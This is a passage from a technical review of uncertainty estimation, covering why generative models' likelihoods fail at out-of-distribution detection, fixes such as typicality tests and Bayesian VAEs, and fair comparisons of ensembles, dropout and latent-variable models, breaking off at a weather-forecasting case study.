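A VAE's density for an input x is an average over the latent variable, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. This is the integral that a CVAE faces, with the input in place of the output. The evidence bound gives a value that is too low. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, get closer with importance sampling. They draw K values of z from the encoder's distribution q(z|x) and compute

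p(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x|zₖ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x)

The division corrects for the fact that the encoder proposes some values of z more often than the prior does.

Suppose z is standard normal, x is z plus normal noise with variance 1, and x = 2. The exact posterior is normal with mean 1 and variance ½, and the true density of x is 0.104. Each draw of z estimates this density as likelihood times prior, divided by posterior density. A draw of z = 1 gives 0.242 × 0.242 / 0.564 = 0.104, and z = 2 gives 0.399 × 0.054 / 0.208 = 0.104. One draw is therefore enough if the encoder gives the exact posterior. Real encoders are approximate, so the estimates differ between draws and the average needs many draws. On a strange image, the encoder may produce values of z that give the image low likelihood, and the logarithm of the estimate then tends to be too low. This error should help detection by making strange inputs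 look even less likely.

Researchers often report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values (3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image). A lower figure means a more probable image.

### House numbers score higher than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow whose density can be computed without sampling, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then tested it on SVHN, photographs of house numbers. They repeated the test with Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST, handwritten digits.

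| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, held out | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

A gap of 1.075 bits over 3,072 values is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigns a typical house number a probability roughly 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN scores lay on the more probable side, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. VAEs and PixelCNN, which generates an image pixel by pixel, showed the same pattern. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

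*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports AUROCs of 0.09 and 0.04 for two VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, so low likelihood ranked almost every pair of images the wrong way round. The VAEs that Glazunov and Zarras (2022) trained on CIFAR-10 in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* reached about 0.60 on the same test. For a VAE trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports 0.982, but Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's VAE got only 0.574. The *Likelihood Regret* model scored just 0.213 on images of a single colour. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones wouldn't help, because the direction of the error depends on the data and on the details of the model.

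### Why simple images score high

Suppose a model describes each pixel value with a bell curve of variance σ², and new data have the same mean but a variance of s². Their average log-density is

−½ log(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²)

which rises as s² falls. Data that vary less than the training data around the same centre always score higher. Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar expression for a restricted version of Glow. They note that the two image collections have similar average pixels and that the variance in SVHN is between 11% and 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. They also tested the explanation directly by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both collections went up.

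If each pixel followed an independent normal distribution, though, pixel variance would account for only about 0.13 of the observed gap of 1.08 bits per dimension. Most of the rest presumably comes from smoothness, since a model that has learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours assigns higher density to images in which neighbouring pixels are alike. Wang and colleagues' results support this. They fitted a single multivariate normal distribution, which captures only variances and correlations, to the CIFAR-10 pixels. It scored 0.02 against SVHN, so the failure doesn't require a deep network.

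Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, state the point in general form. If the unfamiliar images follow a distribution Q and the model is P, then

average log-likelihood = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the unfamiliar data. Take a perfect model of data in which every value is standard normal, and unfamiliar data with a standard deviation of ½. Per value, the unfamiliar data have a divergence of 0.32 nats and an entropy of 0.73, a total of 1.04. The familiar data have a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1.42. The unfamiliar data therefore score 0.38 nats per value higher under a model that makes no errors.

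This example works only because the narrow data are possible under the wide distribution. House numbers don't occur among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give them a density of practically zero. For this reason, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit is probably part of the problem.

If entropy is the problem, subtracting a general reference model's log-likelihood from the trained model's should help, because the entropy appears in both and cancels. The reference can be as simple as PNG compression, in which case the score measures how much better the trained model encodes an image than PNG does. In Wang and colleagues' tests with VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, this score reached 0.86 to 0.90 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but for one of the VAEs it was only 0.39 on faces.

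*Likelihood Regret* uses a correction specific to VAEs, which measures how much the likelihood of one image improves when the posterior is refitted to that image alone. For the VAE trained on house numbers, this correction scored 0.924 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on both random noise and single-colour images, while the PNG ratio scored 0.524 on CIFAR-10 and 0.235 on noise. The correction requires a small optimisation for every input.

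### Probable points and typical points

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Real sequences have about 600 heads because there are so many sequences of that kind.

In a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the point of highest density is far from almost every sample. The density falls with the distance r from the centre as e^(−r²/2), but the volume at that distance grows as r^(d−1), so the most likely distance for a sample is √(d−1). For the 3,072 values of a small colour image, this is 55.4. The standard deviation of the distance is only 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 53 and 58. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. If the centre stands for a plain grey image, that image has the highest density and is still an obvious outlier.

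Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that this explains their earlier result. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high density but never generates anything that looks like one. Their typicality test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M new images, it computes

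| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − average of −log p over the training set |

and compares the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out familiar images, and allow about 1% of those batches to raise a false alarm. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged with Glow.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
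| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test corrects the original failure, but it needs several unfamiliar images together, because averaging over a batch removes much of the variation between single images. This makes it unsuitable for a car that must react to a single strange scene. With single images, Wang and colleagues' version of the test reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.85 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, depending on the model. The test also struggles with some unfamiliar data even in large batches. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, and a flow trained on photographs of faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 images nearly the same likelihoods.

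This happens because the test reduces an image to one number. In the Gaussian example, an input whose values alternate between +1 and −1 lies exactly √3,072 from the centre, so it passes perfectly even though it looks nothing like a random draw. Wang and colleagues propose a test that would catch it. They predict each pixel value from the earlier ones and check whether the errors are still correlated. The errors should look like white noise for familiar images and stay correlated for unfamiliar ones.

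Even a linear version of this test reached 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. That is a good result for the test, but it also shows a weakness in the benchmark, because simple texture is enough to tell the two datasets apart. To test for differences in content, Wang and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and compared it with CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it. The likelihood scores from their VAEs, including the typicality and PNG versions, reached between 0.51 and 0.73, while the white-noise test reached between 0.80 and 0.84. On synthetic images with smaller differences in content, the white-noise test no longer consistently beat plain likelihood.

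### A prior with one peak

A standard VAE draws z from a single Gaussian, but a collection of images may consist of separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a smooth mapping can't split one cluster into two without leaving a region of high density between them. They trained small flows on points from two well-separated clusters and tested them on points in the gap. With a single-peaked prior, the average log-likelihood was only slightly lower in the gap (−4.87) than in the clusters (−3.25). With a two-peaked prior, the average in the gap was −40.11.

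For images they use a mixture of Gaussians that stays fixed during training, and assign each training image to one Gaussian beforehand, by label or by clustering. With trousers and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, they placed the two peaks at +75 and −75 along one axis of z, each with a standard deviation of 1. A point halfway between the peaks then incurs a penalty of about 75²/2, or 2,800 nats. The VAE's average negative log-likelihood for the unfamiliar MNIST digits rose from 1,648 with one peak to 2,822 with two, which gave the digits a lower average likelihood than the clothing, as intended.

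However, one of their controls is evidence against this explanation. If the mismatch between one peak and two clusters were the cause, a single-peaked model trained on sneakers alone should give the digits a low likelihood. Its negative log-likelihood for them was 1,578, which made them even more probable than before. The benefit seems to come largely from the distance between the peaks, which leaves a wide empty region of z where unfamiliar images can land.

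The method also works less well on more varied data. A single class of CIFAR-10 was too diverse, so Kamoi and Kobayashi split two classes into four clusters each and trained on one cluster from each class. House numbers then scored lower with a VAE, but the effect on Glow was limited. They conclude that the approach is hard to apply to complex data even with prior knowledge of the clusters.

### Random decoder weights and disagreement

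The repairs so far keep one set of weights. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato sample many sets of decoder weights that fit the training data, and in one version many encoders too. They do not average the likelihoods, which had failed for the five flows, but measure how much they differ. For M sets of weights θ, the disagreement score is

wₘ = p(x|θₘ) / Σ p(x|θ), score = 1 / Σ wₘ²

The score equals M if all the models assign x the same probability, and approaches 1 if one model assigns it a much higher probability than the others do. A low score therefore signals an unfamiliar input. It reflects epistemic uncertainty about the density of the input instead of the prediction.

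Suppose four decoders give an image log-likelihoods of −2,000, −2,003, −2,005 and −2,010. The normalised weights are 0.947, 0.047, 0.006 and almost 0, and the score is 1.11, close to its minimum, although the log-likelihoods differ by at most half a percent. If the differences were ten times as large, the score would fall only to 1.00, so it barely changes between mild and severe disagreement. The standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, which Glazunov and Zarras use, would rise from 4.2 to 42.

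Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's best version reached an AUROC of 0.921 at distinguishing Fashion-MNIST from MNIST, compared with 0.557 for plain likelihood. For a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.814 and 0.574. When the unfamiliar images were Fashion-MNIST classes left out of training, which are much closer to the training data, the best score was 0.693.

They did not report the direction that had caused the alarm, from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, because their VAE's likelihood worked decently there. Glazunov and Zarras tested every pair in both directions, with 200 sampled decoders per model. These are their AUROCs when they sampled the weights with a noisy form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo:

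| Training data → unfamiliar data | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST → MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average likelihood | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Typicality, single images | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Disagreement score | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of log-likelihoods | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The answer to the question in the paper's title therefore depends on how the different weights are used. Averaging over them barely helps, but comparing the likelihoods across them works well in both directions. The results also depend heavily on the quality of the sampling. With SWAG, which needs little extra computation and fits a bell curve to the weights visited late in training, the standard deviation scored 0.71, 0.59 and 0.20 on the same three pairs. Variational training of the weights gave results close to those in the table, but took up to five times as long as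 training a plain VAE. Each new image also needs 200 likelihood estimates, each of which is an average over draws of z. All of the pairs differ strongly in texture, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar images that resemble the training data in style.

### Density scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use density scores, though rarely the raw likelihood on its own. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls likelihood scoring a central paradigm for detection without labels. A benchmark for brain recordings, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), includes log-likelihood, typicality and DoSE, which estimates how usual a combination of several statistics is. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use a flow to map each input to noise and then test whether that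 noise looks like a random draw, an idea close to the white-noise test. They report that unfamiliar inputs map to highly atypical noise even when their likelihood doesn't look unusual, and that their test doesn't favour simple images.

Another response is to compute the density in a space other than pixels, since a density depends on the units used to record the data. Suppose a quantity x has density e^(−x), which is 0.61 at x = 0.5 and 0.14 at x = 2. If someone records v = e^(−2x) instead, the same two points have densities of 0.82 and 3.69, so their order reverses. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if the unfamiliar data are spread uniformly over the space. This raises the question of which space comes closest to meeting that condition, and they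 suspect that pixels are a poor choice.

Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, an ordinary deterministic image classifier. The diffusion model gives a likelihood for the features and a density for the noise it maps them to. Järve and colleagues compared both with scores that use the same classifier without a density model, such as the distance to the nearest training examples and the temperature-scaled class probability.

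| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of features | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Density of the mapped noise | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Single bell curve on features | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The original failure does not occur in this space. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the likelihood of the features scored 0.93 on SVHN, the same as nearest neighbours. Much of this improvement comes from the classifier, whose training on labels taught it which differences between images matter.

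On ImageNet-200 the density scores performed badly, and the likelihood was near chance on the near sets. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. The single bell curve, a much cruder density, did better there, which supports this explanation. But a larger model would have to close a gap of about 0.3 to match nearest neighbours, and it would need more computation. Training the diffusion model on ImageNet-200 already took almost 19 hours on one graphics processor, while the nearest-neighbour score needs only the stored features of the training images.

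## Comparing fairly with deterministic baselines and ensembles

A score that takes little compute to get from an ordinary classifier can outperform a density model that took far longer to build. Similarly, a plain network with a variance head may do as well as a latent-variable model, which adds a prior network, a posterior network and several settings to tune. Published comparisons often can't show which is better, because the new method got more tuning or more forward passes than the baselines, or a correction that they did not get.

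### Matching the conditions

A fair comparison has five parts.

1. Use the same backbone (the main body of the network) for every method, with the same data splits, preprocessing and training schedule.
2. Include a single network with a variance head among the baselines, or an ordinary classifier if the outputs are classes. Add Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks, each with its own variance head.
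3. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, and pick its settings by the same score on the same validation data.
4. Rescale every method's spread on one held-out set, and test on another.
5. Use the same number of forward passes, and repeat everything with several random seeds.

Unequal tuning can produce a lead by itself. Suppose someone tries 40 settings that are all equally good, and their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 40 will look about 0.02 better than the average, while a baseline that ran once gets no such advantage. Variation between random seeds can also produce a lead. If scores vary by 0.01 between runs, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of 0.008. HetNet's lead of 0.004 over the plain network in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark is half that standard error. Reducing the standard error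 to 0.002 would take about 50 runs of each method.

The number of passes affects the score as well as the forecast. The fair CRPS is more suitable when the models can't use the same number of draws, because the ordinary CRPS of even a perfect forecaster is 20% higher (worse) than it should be with five draws and 2% higher with fifty.

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, show why a fair comparison should include rescaling. They compared a Gaussian process on top of the network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble, using networks that stand in for engineering simulations of airflow and car crashes. The Gaussian process's raw intervals included a learned variance for its leftover errors, while the other two methods' intervals reflected only the disagreement between their samples. After rescaling on validation data, all three had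 close to the right coverage on a separate test set of familiar car shapes. The ranking of the methods still changed with the dataset and the measure, so there may be no single best method.

### Four versions of one model

A comparison with other methods still doesn't explain where a latent-variable model's advantage comes from. For that, the tester needs four versions of the model itself. Take the earlier example of two networks with mean predictions of 10 and 14, a variance of 4 from z in each, and output noise of 1. If the output is proportional to z plus a constant, the total variances are:

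| Version | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| One network, z fixed at its mean | 1 |
| One network, z sampled | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Ensemble, z fixed at its mean | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Ensemble, z sampled | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

Within one network, sampling z and fixing it use the same weights, so any difference in scores comes from the sampling. If sampling improves no score, either z has collapsed or the input already determines the output. Comparing a single network with an ensemble, both with z fixed, measures the benefit of disagreement between networks, which should be largest where data are scarce. For someone who can already run an ensemble, the relevant question is how much sampling z improves it. For someone limited to one network, it is how much worse a single network that samples z performs than an ensemble that does.

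Both middle versions have a variance of 5, so the size of the spread doesn't distinguish them. After rescaling, even versions that started with different variances would have about the same average width. The versions differ in how their spread responds to the input. With ten times as much training data near this input, the ensemble's variance of 4 should fall to about 0.4, while the variance of 4 from z should stay the same. The tester should therefore score all four versions separately on familiar, noisy and unfamiliar inputs. If the full version improves by less than the gains from sampling and from the ensemble combined, the two are partly making the same correction, such as widening intervals that were too narrow.

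The version with z fixed is a poor substitute for a deterministic network, though. In the +1/−1 example, the mean of z is 0, exactly where the output jumps from one value to the other, and the decoder was never trained to give a good single prediction there. Comparing against a separately trained deterministic network with a variance head is a much better test of whether the latent variable was worth including.

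### What each version costs

Suppose a network trains in 10 hours on one processor, has 100 million weights (400 megabytes) and makes a prediction in 20 milliseconds. Adding a latent variable z makes training take 2.6 times as long, as it did for Sohn and colleagues' segmentation network, and the layers after z take a tenth of the prediction time.

| | One plain network | One latent-variable network, 50 draws | Five plain networks | Five latent-variable networks, 10 draws each |
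| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, processor-hours | 10 | 26 | 50 | 130 |
| Stored weights | 400 MB | about 400 MB | 2,000 MB | about 2,000 MB |
| Prediction, z enters late | 20 ms | 118 ms | 100 ms | 190 ms |
| Prediction, z enters at the start | 20 ms | 1,000 ms | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |

The latent-variable network needs half the training and a fifth of the memory of the five-network ensemble. Its prediction time depends on where z enters the network. If z enters late, the shared part takes 18 ms and each draw 2 ms, so 50 draws take about as long as running the five networks. If z enters at the start, the draws take ten times as long as the five networks.

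The ensemble is easier to run in parallel. Five processors can train the members independently and finish in 10 hours, then return a prediction in 20 ms. Several processors can also share the training of one network, but they must exchange updates at every step. The 50 draws can run as one batch on a single processor if it has enough memory for 50 sets of intermediate values. Tangsali and colleagues point out that running ensemble members at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce total computation or storage.

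Some methods approximate an ensemble with less computation. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, starts from a single trained network, randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, and refits the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on familiar data stay almost the same. Repeating this produces members that agree on familiar inputs but can disagree elsewhere. Each member shares the rest of its weights with the original, which substantially reduces training and storage. Prediction still takes more computation as members are added, although they can share the computation before the first changed layer. Quint also notes that members may not disagree more on an unfamiliar input, because the correction sometimes works there too.

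### Latent variables in every unit

Ruffenach's studies of units that each have their own latent variable come close to comparing a sampled z with no z. In the February 2026 study, Ruffenach used a network of these units and a deterministic network with the same architecture and parameter budget to forecast 96 time steps from the previous 336. Each result is an average over five seeds. The table also includes the best variational variant from elsewhere in the study, chosen here by its test error, a choice that favours the latent-variable models.

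| Mean squared error | Deterministic | Variational, in the direct comparison | Best variational variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity use | 0.139 | 0.466 | 0.217 |
| Road traffic | 0.371 | 1.116 | 0.659 |
| Weather | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.183 |

The deterministic network was clearly more accurate on electricity and traffic, and about equally accurate on weather, where results varied by about 0.01 between seeds. The latent-variable model in this comparison has a controller that keeps each unit's latent activity within a set range. The controller suited the weather data but did badly on traffic, where it corrected the units almost constantly.

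Ruffenach presents the latents as a way to observe and adjust uncertainty inside the network, and doesn't claim that they improve accuracy. Training a deterministic network with several seeds measures its robustness across seeds, although the study argues that deterministic networks provide no such measure. The study's own results include this variation, which on electricity was 0.001 for the deterministic network and 0.079 for the variational one. A larger gap in the evidence is that the comparison scored only point forecasts. It can't show whether the forecast spread was any good, and a variance head might have matched it.

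A month later, Ruffenach got a better result with such units in small language models. In the larger of the study's two matched comparisons, on about 20,000 examples, the variational model had a perplexity of 105 and next-word accuracy of 24.0%, compared with 119 and 22.6% for the deterministic model. The deterministic model did best after three passes through the data and then got steadily worse, the usual sign of overfitting, while the variational model was still improving after five. The sampling noise and extra loss terms probably acted as regularisation, but the study did not check this against the natural baseline, a deterministic model with tuned dropout.

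The deterministic model had the lower calibration error in that comparison, 0.035 against 0.051, but the order was reversed in the smaller one. Neither comparison rescaled the probabilities, so these figures are weak evidence of which model would be better calibrated in use. The second and third layers of latents had also collapsed almost completely in the larger run, so any contribution from the latents came from the first layer. A deterministic network has no disagreement between samples by construction. The variational model's samples can disagree, but its weights are also fixed, so the disagreement doesn't reflect uncertainty about the weights. Ruffenach nevertheless reads it as an epistemic signal that the deterministic model lacks.

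### Random weights in part of a network

Sharma and colleagues proved that a few random values are enough to represent almost any predictive distribution. Their experiments ask whether making every weight random helps in practice, using four ways of fitting random weights on eight datasets. They found no systematic benefit. The clearest comparison trained a large image classifier with the kind of variational bound that also trains a CVAE, over three seeds and with five draws per prediction:

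| Random part of the network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (deterministic) | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All weights | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

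The fully random network was worse than the deterministic one on every measure. Sharma and colleagues took tuned settings for these two networks from earlier work and did no tuning for the partly random ones, which makes the good results in the last row more convincing. Randomness in the last block and output layer improved the likelihood on both datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. The input-layer version gave practically the same results as the deterministic network.

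The other methods gave similar results. With the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights, a network with random input and output layers did slightly better than a fully random one that had 900 times as many random weights. With SWAG, a network with random weights in only the input layer and first block beat a fully random network while using an eleventh of the memory, although the fully random one beat the deterministic network under strong corruption. Tests on small tabular datasets also covered a middle range of one input that had been removed from training. In that range, adding more random weights first improved the results and then made them worse.

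The best place for the randomness differed between methods, which somewhat weakens the practical advice. Trying several placements and reporting the best one is tuning, so a fair comparison gives the baseline the same number of tries.

### Switching activation functions at random

The October 2026 study by Sarhangzadeh and colleagues makes a broader comparison at a fixed number of passes. They argue that dropout loses information because it deletes features. Their randomly switching activation functions (the nonlinear step that follows a unit's weighted sum) keep every feature. On each task, they trained their model, Monte Carlo dropout, a five-network ensemble and other baselines with the same backbone, data splits and training schedule. All three methods in the table use five passes per prediction, but the ensemble needs five times as much training.

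| | Monte Carlo dropout | Random switching | Five-network ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.5% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC | 0.842 | 0.951 | 0.919 |
| MiniImageNet, accuracy | 64.7% | 66.9% | 70.5% |
| MiniImageNet against CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.816 | 0.864 | 0.841 |
| Retinal vessels, images from another source, AUROC | 0.822 | 0.905 | 0.896 |
| Aerial roads, images from another source, AUROC | 0.531 | 0.567 | 0.573 |

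Random switching beat dropout in every row. It detected most of the unfamiliar sets at least as well as the ensemble did, but it was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble on MiniImageNet, a set of photographs from ImageNet. No method was much better than guessing on the aerial roads.

The experimental design leaves some doubt about the wins. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues report variation between seeds only for their own method, and only on some tasks. Their classification baselines don't include a plain network scored by its own class probabilities. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, that baseline performed nearly as well as methods that needed much more computation. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also chose the second activation function by comparing five candidates on CIFAR-10, one of the benchmarks in the table.

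Their test of the number of passes shows roughly how noisy the NLL is. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.223 with one pass, 0.162 with five and 0.176 with ten. Averaging more passes can't make the expected NLL worse, so the rise of 0.014 between five and ten passes must be due to chance. The best two activation functions also differed by 0.014. Each extra pass added about two seconds to the run, because the switching happens in every layer and the passes can't share any computation.

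### Why ensembles became the standard

Deep ensembles need no new architecture or loss, and they usually outperform random-weight networks and dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg set out the standard explanation. Many different sets of weights fit the same data, and networks with different random starts end up in different solutions, with badly fitting weights on the paths between them. Dropout and most random-weight networks explore only the neighbourhood of one solution, so their samples resemble each other and the spread is too small.

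Sharma and colleagues examined predictions from three separate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs that had used 512 of Google's specialised processors. The runs agreed on 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on less than 60% of the images under some corruptions. Despite the large amount of computation, each run had evidently explored only part of the range of plausible networks.

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble share the same training data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also measured the uncertainty that comes from the data. They gave the training examples random weights, repeated this 25 times, and trained 25 networks on each version, which made 625 networks for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty due to the data was on average 11% as large as the uncertainty due to random training.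 The figure was 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on photographs of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble tracked the uncertainty due to random training closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

On large datasets, an ensemble captures most of the epistemic uncertainty as this method defines it. On the skin-lesion set, which had only 900 training images, it would miss about 40% of it. Jain and Bates's theory also assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, so it doesn't cover mistakes that all the networks share, such as the missing fast wave in the flow experiments.

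### How much of the lead is calibration

Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that the lead of ensembles narrows once their members are properly calibrated, and that common measures on familiar data overstate the gains from ensembling if testers don't control for calibration. Averaging the members' predictions reduces squared error by the variance of those predictions around their mean. For example, if the members have an average squared error of 5 and their predictions have a variance of 1, the ensemble's squared error is 5 − 1 = 4.

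Suppose that each member is overconfident and predicts a variance of 3. The ensemble's variance is the average predicted variance plus the disagreement, 3 + 1 = 4, which happens to match its error exactly. The ensemble looks well calibrated although none of its members is. If we treat every forecast as a bell curve, the ensemble's NLL is 0.19 lower than a single member's. Rescaling the single member's variance from 3 to 5 takes almost no computation and reduces the gap to 0.11. The remaining gap is a real improvement, due to the ensemble's smaller error.

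Rescaling the members first can also go wrong. If each member predicts the correct variance of 5, the ensemble's predicted variance is 6 but its squared error is 4, so its intervals are too wide. The tester should combine the members and then rescale the result. Gillis and Trappenberg add that comparisons should match total computation where possible, since much of the apparent advantage comes from training several times as many networks.

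### Compressing an ensemble into one latent-factor model

An ensemble's prediction cost can fall after training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, treat each trained member as one random draw of a function, and train a single smaller network to describe the distribution of those functions:

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · z

The network outputs a mean μ(x) and a short vector Φ(x), and its prediction is μ(x) + Φ(x)·z, where z is a vector of independent standard normal variables. As in a neural process, each z fixes a whole function, so z represents uncertainty about the function rather than noise. The variance is the sum of the squares of Φ(x), so a regression model doesn't need to sample z. If Φ is (3, 4) at one input and (3, 0) at another, the standard deviations are 5 and 3, and the two predictions have a correlation of 9/(5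 × 3) = 0.6. The compressed model therefore keeps the correlation between an ensemble's errors at different inputs, which separate variances wouldn't capture.

Training alternates between estimating the z that best explains each ensemble member and updating the network. Park and colleagues compared the result with the original ensemble, with an ensemble of small networks that each copy one member, and with an earlier method that fits a distribution over class probabilities directly:

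| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | Calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ensemble | 94.2% | 0.154 | 0.9% | 81.4% | 0.717 | 1.4% |
| Latent-factor model | 93.4% | 0.225 | 2.8% | 79.7% | 0.897 | 9.5% |
| Ensemble of small networks | 92.9% | 0.238 | 3.9% | 79.3% | 1.041 | 12.9% |
| Distribution over class probabilities | 90.9% | 0.286 | 2.1% | 67.6% | 1.236 | 7.4% |

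The latent-factor model had the best accuracy and NLL of the compressed versions, but it performed considerably worse than the original ensemble. Its calibration error on CIFAR-100 was almost seven times the ensemble's. The method that predicts class probabilities had lower calibration errors but was much less accurate. Rescaling all of them on the same held-out data would probably have changed these gaps.

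The compression doesn't reduce training compute, because the full ensemble has to be trained first. Its quality also depends on the inputs used to compare the student with the ensemble. Park and colleagues recommend held-out data that resemble the test data, and their error bound grows with the distance between a new input and the nearest of these inputs. Their experiment on distribution shift retrained the last layer on CIFAR-10 images with swapped labels, so it doesn't test whether the spread widens on unfamiliar inputs, where the ensemble's disagreement may well be lost.

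### Choosing a method

Some problems fit more than one row of the table below. If you expect both several valid outcomes and unfamiliar inputs, you can train several latent-variable models and pool their samples, which is the 130-hour option in the cost example.

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several valid outcomes, each with many parts that must fit together | Latent-variable model (for a single number, a mixture density network is simpler) | One draw of z gives one complete outcome | z collapses, so compare with z fixed at its mean |
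| Scarce data | Ensemble with variance heads, possibly with randomly reweighted training examples | Disagreement shows how little the data settle, and reweighting adds the part that random starts miss | Variance heads that fit the few examples too closely |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Ensemble, plus a check on the input itself, such as its distance from stored training features | Separately trained networks extrapolate differently | All members agree on the same wrong answer |
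| Tight prediction budget | One network with a variance head, rescaled on held-out data, or a compressed ensemble if training is cheap | One pass per prediction | The width means little far from the training data |

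## A worked case: forecasting weather beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting is a demanding test of these methods because a warming climate keeps producing temperatures above any in the training data. Each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days.

Physics-based models forecast the weather by solving equations for the atmosphere. AI models learn to forecast it from past weather data, usually ERA5, a global reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic AI models, so each gives one forecast for a given starting state. They are usually compared with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Centre also runs a physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, called the European ensemble below.

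### The case against the deterministic models

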